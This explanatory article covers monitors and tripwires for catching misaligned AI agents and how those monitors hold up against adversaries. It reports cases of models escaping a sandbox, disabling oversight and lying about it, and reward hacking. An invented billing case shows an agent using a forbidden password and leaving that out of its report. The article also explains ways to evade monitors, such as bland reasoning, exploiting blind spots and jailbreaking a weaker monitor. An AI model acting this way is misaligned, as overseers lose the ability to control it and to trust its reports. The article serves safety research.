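# Monitors and Tripwires for Early Signs of Misaligned AI, and Their Robustness to Adversaries

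## What monitors and tripwires are

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that examines another AI system's activity and flags what looks dangerous. The monitor is often an AI model, because AI systems now produce far more text and commands than people have time to read. A tripwire is a condition set in advance that, if met, signals that the watched system may be misaligned and triggers an alarm or a stop. Safety researchers have proposed using the two together to catch a misaligned system before it does serious damage.

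Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can stop them. Companies are instead experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, halt the agents responsible and shut down the resources those agents need. These defences depend on accurate detection, which is harder than it is for a smoke alarm because an AI system, unlike a fire, might change its behaviour to avoid being detected.

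### Agents and misalignment

A simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an AI agent keeps working. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that carries out complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Most agents run on a loop. A language model receives a goal, writes some reasoning about it and then issues a command, such as opening a file or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text. The model then writes more reasoning and issues the next command. The loop can run for minutes or for weeks.

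An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can start with a goal that only approximates what people wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Misalignment can also start when a system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

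Misalignment in a working agent can look like too much persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which told participants to submit their results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside internet, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. The model was completing its task in a way its users had ruled out, and nothing in the account suggests that it aimed to cause harm.

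### What a monitor can read

The most obvious things to watch are an agent's actions, such as the commands it issues, the files it opens, and the connections it makes. Ordinary software can record these, so the log need not depend on the agent's own account of its work. Most serious harm also leaves some trace in the log, because an agent has to act to delete data or steal a password. However, the log doesn't show the purpose of an action, so a record of a copied folder could reflect a backup or a theft.

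The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, often shows the purpose of the model's action. Bengio and colleagues say that reading it is an effective way to spot flaws in how models reason, but that it can be unreliable. The text may not be a complete account of the computation that led to the action.

An activation probe monitors a model's internal activity rather than its text. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. The probe is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, to tell the categories apart. It takes little compute to run and doesn't depend on the model writing anything incriminating. But it gives a score without an explanation, and Bengio and colleagues judge that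 current methods of this type still lack robustness and reliability.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, adds messages between agents to the list. These matter more as developers deploy teams of agents, though an action log can include them, since sending a message is an action. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a study based on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about how much monitoring actions will help prevent harm. A developer that can reliably block or reverse a suspicious action has less need to know the reasoning behind it. Otherwise, the developer needs strong evidence that the model is aligned before releasing it, and action logs from later use come too late to provide that evidence.

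A developer can combine the sources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

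### Three meanings of "tripwire"

Writers on AI use the word for three different things, and the differences matter.

In the oldest of these uses, a tripwire monitors an advanced AI while it runs and shuts it down on detecting an anomaly that suggests it is unsafe. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines tripwires this way and describes two types. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to some feature of the program's execution, such as code running where it should not, and doesn't require understanding what the AI is thinking. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires, since nobody had yet developed the algorithms that such an AI would use. Models that reason in readable text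 have since made a rough version possible, in which a monitor scores the chain of thought and stops the session if the score exceeds a set threshold.

"Tripwire" can also mean a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that a well-aligned model would leave alone. For example, a developer might deliberately leave a weakness in a test environment and watch whether the model exploits it. Babcock and colleagues had already considered fake escape paths. UK AISI describes current honeypots as controlled scenarios for eliciting misaligned behaviour before a model's release, and reports that experts disagree about whether the resulting evidence is meaningful.

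The policy literature uses "tripwire" in a third sense. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, applies the word to capabilities. Its tripwires are part of if-then commitments, under which a company whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain protections in place or delay development or release. One candidate is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Because a threshold like this concerns what a model can do, even a perfectly obedient model could cross it.

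Crossing such a threshold can, however, lead a company to install a monitor. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety policy. It then extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools. Capability thresholds are otherwise a separate subject, so from here on "tripwire" means a detector on a running system or a planted temptation, and "capability threshold" means what Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

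### What works against a monitor

An adversary is anything that pushes a monitor towards error. The familiar kind is a human attacker, who may word a request to look innocent or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will later read. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring and control mechanisms prevent many unintentional harms but remain imperfect, especially against malicious attacks optimised to make them fail.

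The monitored model can also be an adversary. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Babcock and colleagues expected similar behavior from an unsafe advanced AI, which would have reason to falsify tests and to bypass or remove its tripwires. They proposed internal security boundaries to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they were.

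The remaining adversary is a training process, which can undermine a monitor without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor does not recognise, and training reinforces whichever occurs. Flags become rarer in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the monitor's output which has happened. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which optimising a system on a monitor's scores made the monitoring less reliable.

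Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct answers on inputs chosen to make it fail. A monitor that is accurate on everyday activity can still have very little adversarial robustness.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding sessions a day with AI agents, and in 10 of them the agent breaks a rule. The base rate (the share of monitored activity that involves misbehaviour) is 1%. A monitor flags 8 of the 10 bad sessions, so its recall (the share of misbehaviour it flags) is 80%. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless sessions, so its false positive rate (the share of harmless activity it flags) is 10%.

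The company's reviewers therefore receive 107 flags, of which 8 are real. Most of the alarms are false, even though neither error rate sounds terrible, because harmless sessions are much more common than bad ones. Babcock and colleagues foresaw that developers might start to ignore or switch off tripwires that seem to raise false alarms.

### An invented case

A company asks an agent to repair a failing test in its billing software. The test needs settings from a locked file, which also holds the password to the live customer database. The table shows what happens during the session. The probe's score runs from 0 (ordinary work) to 1 (rule-breaking).

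| Step | Action log | Chain of thought | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent tries to open the settings file; access denied | The test needs the database settings. | 0.04 |
| 2 | Agent searches other folders for the same settings | The settings may exist somewhere else. | 0.11 |
| 3 | Agent opens an old backup of the file, which nobody had locked | This file is off limits, but the backup has the same password. | 0.83 |
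| 4 | Agent logs in to the customer database | Now the test can run. | 0.79 |
| 5 | Agent reports that the test passes and leaves out how | No need to mention the backup. | 0.88 |

A monitor that judges one action at a time would probably let all of this through, because coding agents routinely open files and log in to databases. Only a monitor that reviews the whole session can connect the refusal at step 1 with the copy at step 3. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model, which worked around a block through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The company responded with a monitor that reviews the entire sequence and can pause the session.

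The chain of thought gives the clearest evidence, because at step 3 it shows that the agent had noticed the ban. In OpenAI's case, the model also wrote openly in its reasoning that it was getting around a security check. If the invented agent had written only that the backup folder contained the settings, the text would be consistent with an honest mistake and would give a monitor little more evidence than the log does. The probe's score also jumps at step 3, but a reviewer who saw only that score would know where to look and not what the agent had done wrong.

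Suppose the company also has a tripwire. Its security team has decided beforehand that if a coding session opens any copy of a locked file, the session stops. The tripwire fires at step 3, before the agent can use the password. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. Here it is the gap between steps 3 and 4. A tripwire on the database login would have fired only when the agent was logging in, leaving little or no lead time.

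If a monitor runs in parallel with the agent without delaying its actions, that gap can disappear. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. The guide also treats a flag as a reason for review, not proof of wrongdoing. That caution applies here because a colleague might have left the backup unlocked so that agents could use it.

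The security team could also turn the backup into a planted temptation by adding a false password that opens nothing and sets off an alarm when anyone tries it. The alarm would reveal an agent that tries the password, without exposing customer data. An agent that doesn't try it is harder to interpret, because it may be respecting the lock or it may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes or suspects it is being tested.

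An adversary would change the evidence available to the monitors. If a human attacker had planted a note in the project telling agents to use the backup, the reasoning at step 3 would cite the note and look authorised. A model acting against its monitor could write bland reasoning, and so could a model that had no plan to hide anything but whose training had penalised any mention of locked files. In all of these cases, the action log still shows a refusal followed by a copy of the refused file, and the tripwire on that copy still fires, unless the agent has found a route the security team did not anticipate.

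## The argument for watchdog systems and early tripwires

The case for such detectors is older than today's AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes two broad approaches: trying to give the machine good motives and limiting what it can do. Tripwires belong to the second approach, as does isolating the machine from the outside world. In Bostrom's version, the developer tests the machine without its knowledge, and the tripwire might check its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking.

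Grace notes that a tripwire may only delay the problem. After the shutdown, the developer still has no AI system that is safe to use at full capacity, and a less careful rival may build one with no limits. She adds that this could be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI system might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied the idea to reward hacking, a fault that researchers could already study. Developers often train an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for good work, and the system may find a way to collect the reward without doing the work. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. The paper suggests planting temptations for such a system and stopping it as soon as it takes one. An early alarm is valuable because a system that has found an easy source of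 reward has no incentive to give it up.

According to the paper, these "trip wires" would not solve reward hacking, though they might reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. A sufficiently capable agent might also recognise one and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a tripwire that needs no planted temptation. If an AI scores much higher on a task than its developers expected, they assume that it has broken containment and is changing the score directly, and the tripwire deactivates it. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't require understanding the AI's reasoning. But it would also stop a system that had found a legitimate strategy that worked unexpectedly well, and it would miss one that inflated its score only a little.

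Babcock and colleagues focused more on where to place tripwires. They compared a semantic tripwire to a software assertion, a line of code that halts a program if a condition is false. A program can normally read its own assertions, but they wanted tripwires outside the memory the AI can access, so that it could not study them for workarounds. They also wanted traps in the outer layers of a containment system. An AI would then have to break the inner layers before it could examine the traps, and each failed attempt could set off an alarm and make the AI lose its progress. They feared that apparent false alarms might lead developers to switch the tripwires off, and that the results could be disastrous.

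### The watchdog and the risk equation

These early texts mostly describe a tripwire guarding one machine under test. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made monitoring a separate research field with equal standing to alignment. The paper compared future AI systems to nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators avoid most catastrophes partly because they get early warnings. For AI, the warning would come from an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever differs from it. A flag could alert a person and also trigger a fail-safe, such as switching the system to a more cautious mode. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors to have high recall, and few enough false alarms that operators would not tire of the warnings.

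An anomaly detector has a clear advantage over a fixed rule because nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. In the invented billing case, the tripwire on copies of locked files works only because the security team thought to watch for copying. A detector trained on ordinary coding sessions might flag something the team had never considered.

However, unusual activity and dangerous activity are different. The billing agent's login to the customer database would look like many legitimate logins, while a harmless agent on a strange task could look very anomalous. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) suggested looking for anomalies in the computation behind an output, since two models can produce the same output for different reasons. They considered it an open question how to define normal computation inside a model.

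Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, place monitoring within a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs only show that the factors interact, so the formula isn't meant to produce a number. It is useful because it separates different ways to make something safer. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using a less dangerous chemical (hazard), building its plant far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

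Hendrycks and Mazeika assign alignment research to the hazard term, monitoring to exposure and robustness to vulnerability. In the billing case, better training would make the agent less likely to go after a forbidden password. If the agent went after the password anyway, a monitor that stops the session would shorten the time the agent could reach customer data. Good backups would limit the damage if the agent deleted something.

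An extended version of the formula divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI, in which case the risk has no upper limit. A monitor therefore has to succeed before people lose control, which is why they ask for an AI "watchdog" that reliably finds and triages rogue AI systems "with substantial lead time". They also expect anomaly detectors to supply tripwires for AI systems that nobody yet considers safe. Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks made the same two requests in their 2022 online series on pragmatic AI safety, and added that tripwires could help expose early misaligned systems before they cause damage.

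Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose a monitor stops nine out of ten potential disasters. One-tenth of the disasters remain, so the monitor adds one nine, however reliable the system was before. But this calculation assumes that the monitor does as well on real disasters as it did on the failures its developers used to test it.

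### Objections to early detection

Woodside and Hendrycks make the case for each research area and list criticisms of it. They answer only one of the main criticisms of anomaly detection, but their wider argument and later work can help answer the others.

One criticism is that detection will come too late to be useful, because a rogue model will already be almost unstoppable. Whether this is right depends largely on how AI develops. There may be a period in which a misaligned system is capable enough to misbehave but too weak to resist correction. During that period, a detector would have something to find and people would have time to act. Woodside and Hendrycks seem to expect such a period, since their list of things to detect includes rogue systems already causing harm on a smaller scale.

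Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), similarly assumes that general capabilities will not jump suddenly if inputs such as computing power grow gradually. The plan calls this approximate continuity. It also considers it plausible that AI will automate AI research and speed up progress dramatically, so developers might see warning signs in several successive models and still have very little time to respond.

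The contrary assumption is a hard takeoff, in which an AI reaches some critical point and then improves itself very rapidly. Babcock and colleagues thought this possibility made it especially important to monitor whether an AI can modify itself. A tripwire on self-modification could fire near the start of a takeoff, probably earlier than one triggered by visible harm. In a discussion of Bostrom's book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, legal scholar John Danaher likewise reports that controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

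Some early readers of Bostrom doubted that time would be so short. Grace quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who suggested pulling the plug by hand, even if that meant shutting down the power station. If that were practical, even a late alarm would be valuable. Cutting the power looks much less practical for systems that run across many computers in different places.

Another criticism is that a detector protects people from a dangerous AI without making the AI less dangerous. Catching a system in a lie does not remove its tendency to lie, and for other high-risk technologies, prevention is preferable to protection. In the risk equation, monitoring does not reduce the hazard term. But developers who try to remove a hazard need some way to check whether they have succeeded, and a detector can help them do that and find what to fix. Monitoring might also deter some misbehaviour, because Hendrycks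 and Mazeika argue that making adversarial behaviour less worthwhile can push adversaries to behave better. Deterrence would work only on a system that takes into account the chance of getting caught.

Woodside and Hendrycks also note the worry that better detection would make totalitarianism more feasible. They give no answer, and a complete one is hard to find. Watching AI agents is different from watching citizens, but an agent's log includes what its user asked for. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to catch malicious human users, and Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. A developer can limit the danger by storing less data and controlling who sees the flags, but a government that wants to watch its citizens can run a monitor without those limits.

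Woodside and Hendrycks respond to the criticism that smarter models will make anomalies easy to detect, so there is little need to work on the problem now. They reply that even a superintelligence would be unlikely to notice every rare event as soon as it began, or every malicious actor with a new strategy, so better detection would still give more time to respond.

Evidence from that period gives the criticism some support. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but they add that researchers could improve detection without raising accuracy. Accuracy alone clearly wasn't enough, because in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous. General ability probably helps more when the monitor is a language model that can follow what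 an agent is doing, and Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to benefit from it. But the monitored models are improving too, so a more capable monitor may have a harder job.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's book also describes a problem for any safety method that relies on watching behaviour. An AI with bad goals might cooperate while it is weak, because cooperation earns trust and keeps people from shutting it down. As it grows more capable, it might behave even better, until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long record of good behaviour could come from a safe AI or from a dangerous one that is waiting.

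Hendrycks and Mazeika compare deceptive AI agents to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. The cars appeared clean in tests but performed better on the road. Future AI agents could also change strategy under monitoring and hide their deception until the monitors clear them or they can overpower the monitors. The comparison is imperfect because people at Volkswagen deliberately chose to cheat, whereas an AI would have to arrive at the strategy through its training or its own reasoning. But it does show that a test can produce accurate measurements and still mislead people about what happens outside the test.

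A test is much less informative if misaligned models usually recognise it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are misaligned, and every aligned model passes the test. If 20 of the misaligned models also pass, they make up 20 of the 920 models that pass, so the misaligned share falls from 10% to about 2%. But if the misaligned models usually recognise the test and 95 of them pass, the share is 95 out of 995, or about 9.5%, and the developers have learned almost nothing. In general, if a share p of models is misaligned and a share m of those pass, the share of misaligned models among those that pass is pm / (pm + 1 − p).

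A second test helps if a model that fools the first might fail the second. If one-fifth of misaligned models pass each test, and the results are independent, only 4 in 100 pass both. But a model that passes the first test because it can recognise tests in general will probably pass the second as well.

Part of the answer to this problem is to monitor an agent during all of its real work, so that it has no unwatched period to wait for. Similarly, measuring a car's exhaust on the road can expose an engine that runs clean only in tests. This approach works if the first serious misdeed is small enough for people to survive or slow enough for them to interrupt, but it fails if the AI waits until it can overpower the monitor.

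The case for early tripwires is that a misaligned AI would have to hide its goals from the time it first has them to avoid detection. A model that has only recently become capable of deception may not be good at it yet, and might take a planted opportunity to misbehave that a later model would recognise as a test. There may be no such stage, but if there is, a developer without tripwires would miss the chance to learn from it.

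Researchers can also study hidden behaviour on a small scale using trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately built into a model. A model with a trojan acts normally until it meets a secret trigger, then reliably misbehaves. Hendrycks and Mazeika call trojans a microcosm for studying treacherous turns, since researchers can plant one and see whether a detector finds it. This is only a preliminary test of the detector, because, as Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledge, a real AI's hidden plans might be more complex than a planted trojan or hidden in a very different way.

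Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such a system gained a dangerous ability that could get it shut down, it would have a reason to use that ability, and the shutdown would alert its developers. The system would be trying to set off a tripwire, whereas most tripwires depend on an AI failing to avoid them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome the objection that the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. But the proposal also requires developers to give an AI exactly the goal they chose, and misalignment is a failure to do that.

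Danaher objects to the idea of the treacherous turn itself. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, he compares Bostrom's reasoning to that of sceptical theists, who argue that people know too much less than God to conclude that an apparently pointless evil really is pointless. In his version for the IEET, Danaher says that the treacherous turn blocks the inference from an AI's apparent safety to its real safety, and that this kind of scepticism has serious drawbacks. It is unclear what could count as evidence of safety if good behaviour never can.

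Danaher's objection is strongest against the claim that we learn nothing from observation. The arithmetic supports the more moderate view that a passed test is informative to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed it. Developers therefore have reason to measure how often deliberately misaligned models pass their tests, instead of only counting how many tests their own model has passed.

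### Bumpers and tiered monitoring

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes a plan for developing AI based on early detection. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Under this plan, developers train a model in the usual way and audit it at several points, using methods that range from behavioural tests to examining its internal workings. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model seems well aligned, they release it and continue to monitor it, looking for the cause if a serious warning sign appears. The author presents the opinions as personal, but says that the hypothesis behind the plan has motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

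The plan depends on detecting misalignment before it causes unrecoverable harm. The essay argues that any single method will probably be too unreliable, but that about half a dozen good and largely independent methods would together be very hard to evade, at least for a model roughly as capable as a human expert. Such a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that researchers can read, and distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones.

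As evidence, the essay cites an auditing trial in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. It also reports that evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, which Anthropic then partly corrected. The essay adds that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a misaligned model that evaded every test would not have been counted.

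Repeating the process also creates a risk that the essay calls selection pressure. The formula for the treacherous turn helps explain it. Suppose the audits miss one misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts to get a model that passes, and that model has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, they will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned, even though the audits are equally good. A long run of failures should therefore make developers less confident that the model that eventually passes is aligned.

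This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but the odds could be worse in practice. Developers change the training in response to what the audits find, so they may gradually select for models that the audits can't catch. The essay suggests that excellent implementations of all its methods might survive thousands of repetitions, while two or three methods could fail after only a handful. It also predicts that its main assumptions will start to fail for substantially superhuman models, which might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of.

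Shah and colleagues plan more explicitly for a misaligned model getting through. Their first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Their second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has access to a company's systems but might be working against it. This means limiting what the model can reach, logging what it does and looking for anomalies.

Monitoring in this plan is tiered, as in OpenAI's later system of classifiers and investigators. The expensive monitor receives only the cases that the cheap one flags. This saves money, but if the cheap monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour, the two together cannot catch more than 80%. Shah and colleagues call the wider approach defence in depth, meaning that one safeguard can stop what another misses. Here, other measures, such as access limits, have to stop what the cheap monitor misses.

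Shah and colleagues describe their plan as a research agenda with many open problems. One goal is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, based on supervision. Developers would argue that they would notice any harmful outputs from the AI and intervene in time to prevent the harm. To test this, a red team trying to break the safeguards would train or instruct a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a real attack and see how far it got. The argument would also have to hold if the AI monitors were misaligned and withheld what they found.

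## Why monitors must withstand adversaries, and how robust they need to be

Red teams test whether a monitor can withstand adversaries. Hendrycks and Mazeika stated this requirement in 2022, writing that people and AI systems will monitor for destructive behaviour and that the monitoring systems "need to be robust to adversaries". Woodside and Hendrycks used the same sentence in their online series that year.

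If a monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in its developers' test set, an agent whose misbehaviour closely resembles the test cases has about a one in five chance of escaping notice each time. But if an agent knows which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor misses, it can stick to those, and the monitor will catch almost nothing even though its recall on the test set is still 80%.

### What the requirement covers

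Most research on adversarial robustness at the time dealt with a narrower problem, usually involving image classifiers. The attacker starts with an image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered image x′ that it labels wrongly, under the condition

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures the size of the change, and ε is the maximum allowed, usually small enough that a person would see the same picture. This limit lets researchers define the problem precisely and compare defences fairly.

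An adversary trying to get past a monitor has no such limit. Let H be the set of harmful things an agent could do, s(a) the monitor's suspicion score for an activity a, and t the score that triggers an alarm. The adversary needs only one a in H for which s(a) < t. That activity doesn't have to resemble anything harmless, or any attack the developers have seen before. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of malware, which only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to look almost identical to a legitimate program. Someone trying to fool a copyright filter can rotate the whole image instead of adjusting a few pixels.

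*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already proposed a contest without the size limit. Defenders would submit image classifiers, and attackers could use any image whose correct label was unambiguous. The attackers would win by finding an image that a classifier mislabeled with high confidence.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also dropped the assumption that a person is available to spot a visibly strange input. This matters for monitoring because people rarely look at activity that the monitor has passed. Their ideal system would stay reliable against novel attacks and against adversaries with plenty of computing power, time or attempts, and it would detect when it was being attacked. Detecting attacks may be as valuable as withstanding them, since a failed attack that sets off an alarm gives developers a strong reason to investigate.

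### FAR.AI's argument about helpers

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, extended the concern to most plans for aligning AI. Its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI (the main system) use other AI systems (helpers) to train or check it.
2. An adversary with moderate resources can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, so it can exploit the helpers.
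3. The main system may have both the ability and the incentive to do this.
4. The helpers may therefore reward or approve a main system that is misaligned.

The main system's ability to exploit a monitor depends on both computing power and information. With black-box access, the main system has only rough information about how the monitor works. With gray-box access, it can also send the monitor inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, it has the monitor's code and internal numbers.

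The incentive is greatest when the helper's score is also the training signal. As with training that penalises flags, the main system doesn't need to be plotting anything. FAR.AI points out that the adversary could be a fairly simple optimisation process.

The essay rates five approaches to alignment by this risk. The ratings are its own subjective judgements.

| Approach | Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
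|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Scores the main system's output during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Supports training in which the main system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | Imitates people, then tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
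| Auditing tools | Tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A monitor that only watches a finished model is most like an auditing tool. The model gets no reward for fooling it and may not know how it works. But FAR.AI warns that using an auditing tool to decide whether to abandon or adjust a training run creates some selection pressure toward models that fool the tool. The same pressure threatens the "bumpers" plan. If developers train the model on the monitor's flags, the monitor becomes much more like a reward model, and the risk that the model learns to fool it rises.

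The claim that current systems are exploitable rested partly on a decade of research on image classifiers. The best classifiers got 91.0% of images right in a standard test when nobody was attacking them. One of the best defences in 2023 could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of the images if the attacker could make only a minute change to each. When the limit on changes was three times as large, though still too small for people to see, it could guarantee only 54.6%. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

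Still, these classifiers were not much better than people at recognising images, and a more capable system might have fewer weaknesses. Researchers from FAR.AI and several universities tested this with the board game Go.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose Go because they expected such a program to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo was far better than any human and had learned by playing an opponent that was always trying to beat it.

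The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had gray-box access, so it could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position but not the network's internal numbers. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and most amateurs could beat the adversary.

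Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Fixing a known weakness also failed to protect it. Wang and colleagues had earlier used much less compute to train an adversary that beat KataGo when KataGo did no searching. They blocked that adversary's trick with a hand-written rule, but when they repeated the training, the new adversary found a completely different weakness.

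Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after the researchers retrained that adversary against it, the adversary won 92% of games. The retraining used only 8% as much computing power as the defence.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat nearly all of the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games at one superhuman setting.
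- **A different type of neural network.** The new program was vulnerable to the same general kind of attack.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on one strategy that people find easy to understand and defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the general pattern. A monitor could have the same weakness if its developers train it on every evasion they find and then test it only on those.

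Tseng and colleagues also suggest three measures of robustness that could apply to AI agents as well as Go programs. A robust system should not make disastrous mistakes that a person would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing power, and the system should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer. For a monitor, the computing power needed to train a successful adversary may be the most practical measure, because developers can estimate how much effort it takes to find a weakness even though they can't prove that none exists.

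The Go results are good evidence that superhuman ability doesn't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence about how often a monitored agent would evade its monitor. The Go adversary had a frozen opponent, could practise as much as its trainers' budget allowed, and faced no consequences for losing practice games. A deployed agent may have none of these advantages.

### When robustness might arrive

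In March 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before anyone developed transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It gave a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These were subjective estimates.

The essay counted the problem as solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This was meant to be a low bar, which a system could meet even if people could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. Even so, the estimates implied an 80% chance that the first transformative systems would arrive while the helpers used to align them were still exploitable.

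For this reason, FAR.AI was more excited about "fault tolerant" alignment, which would work even if some helpers failed. Developers would keep the main system from interacting with its helpers unnecessarily and, as in the "bumpers" plan, use several independent kinds of helper. Independence is hard to achieve because an attack on one model often works on another. In the Go research, the adversary could beat other superhuman programs it had never trained against, though the essay reports that it won only about 3% of those games. A developer who uses three similar language models as monitors may therefore get much less protection than three independent monitors would provide.

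### Rare disasters and everyday errors

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier worked on adversarial robustness at the safety research group Redwood Research, gave a narrower reason why monitors need to be robust. His post in *Buck's Shortform* concerns trusted monitoring, in which developers use a weaker, trusted model to review the actions of a stronger, untrusted one. The stronger model might get a dangerous action approved by jailbreaking the monitor, which means finding an input that makes it break its own rules.

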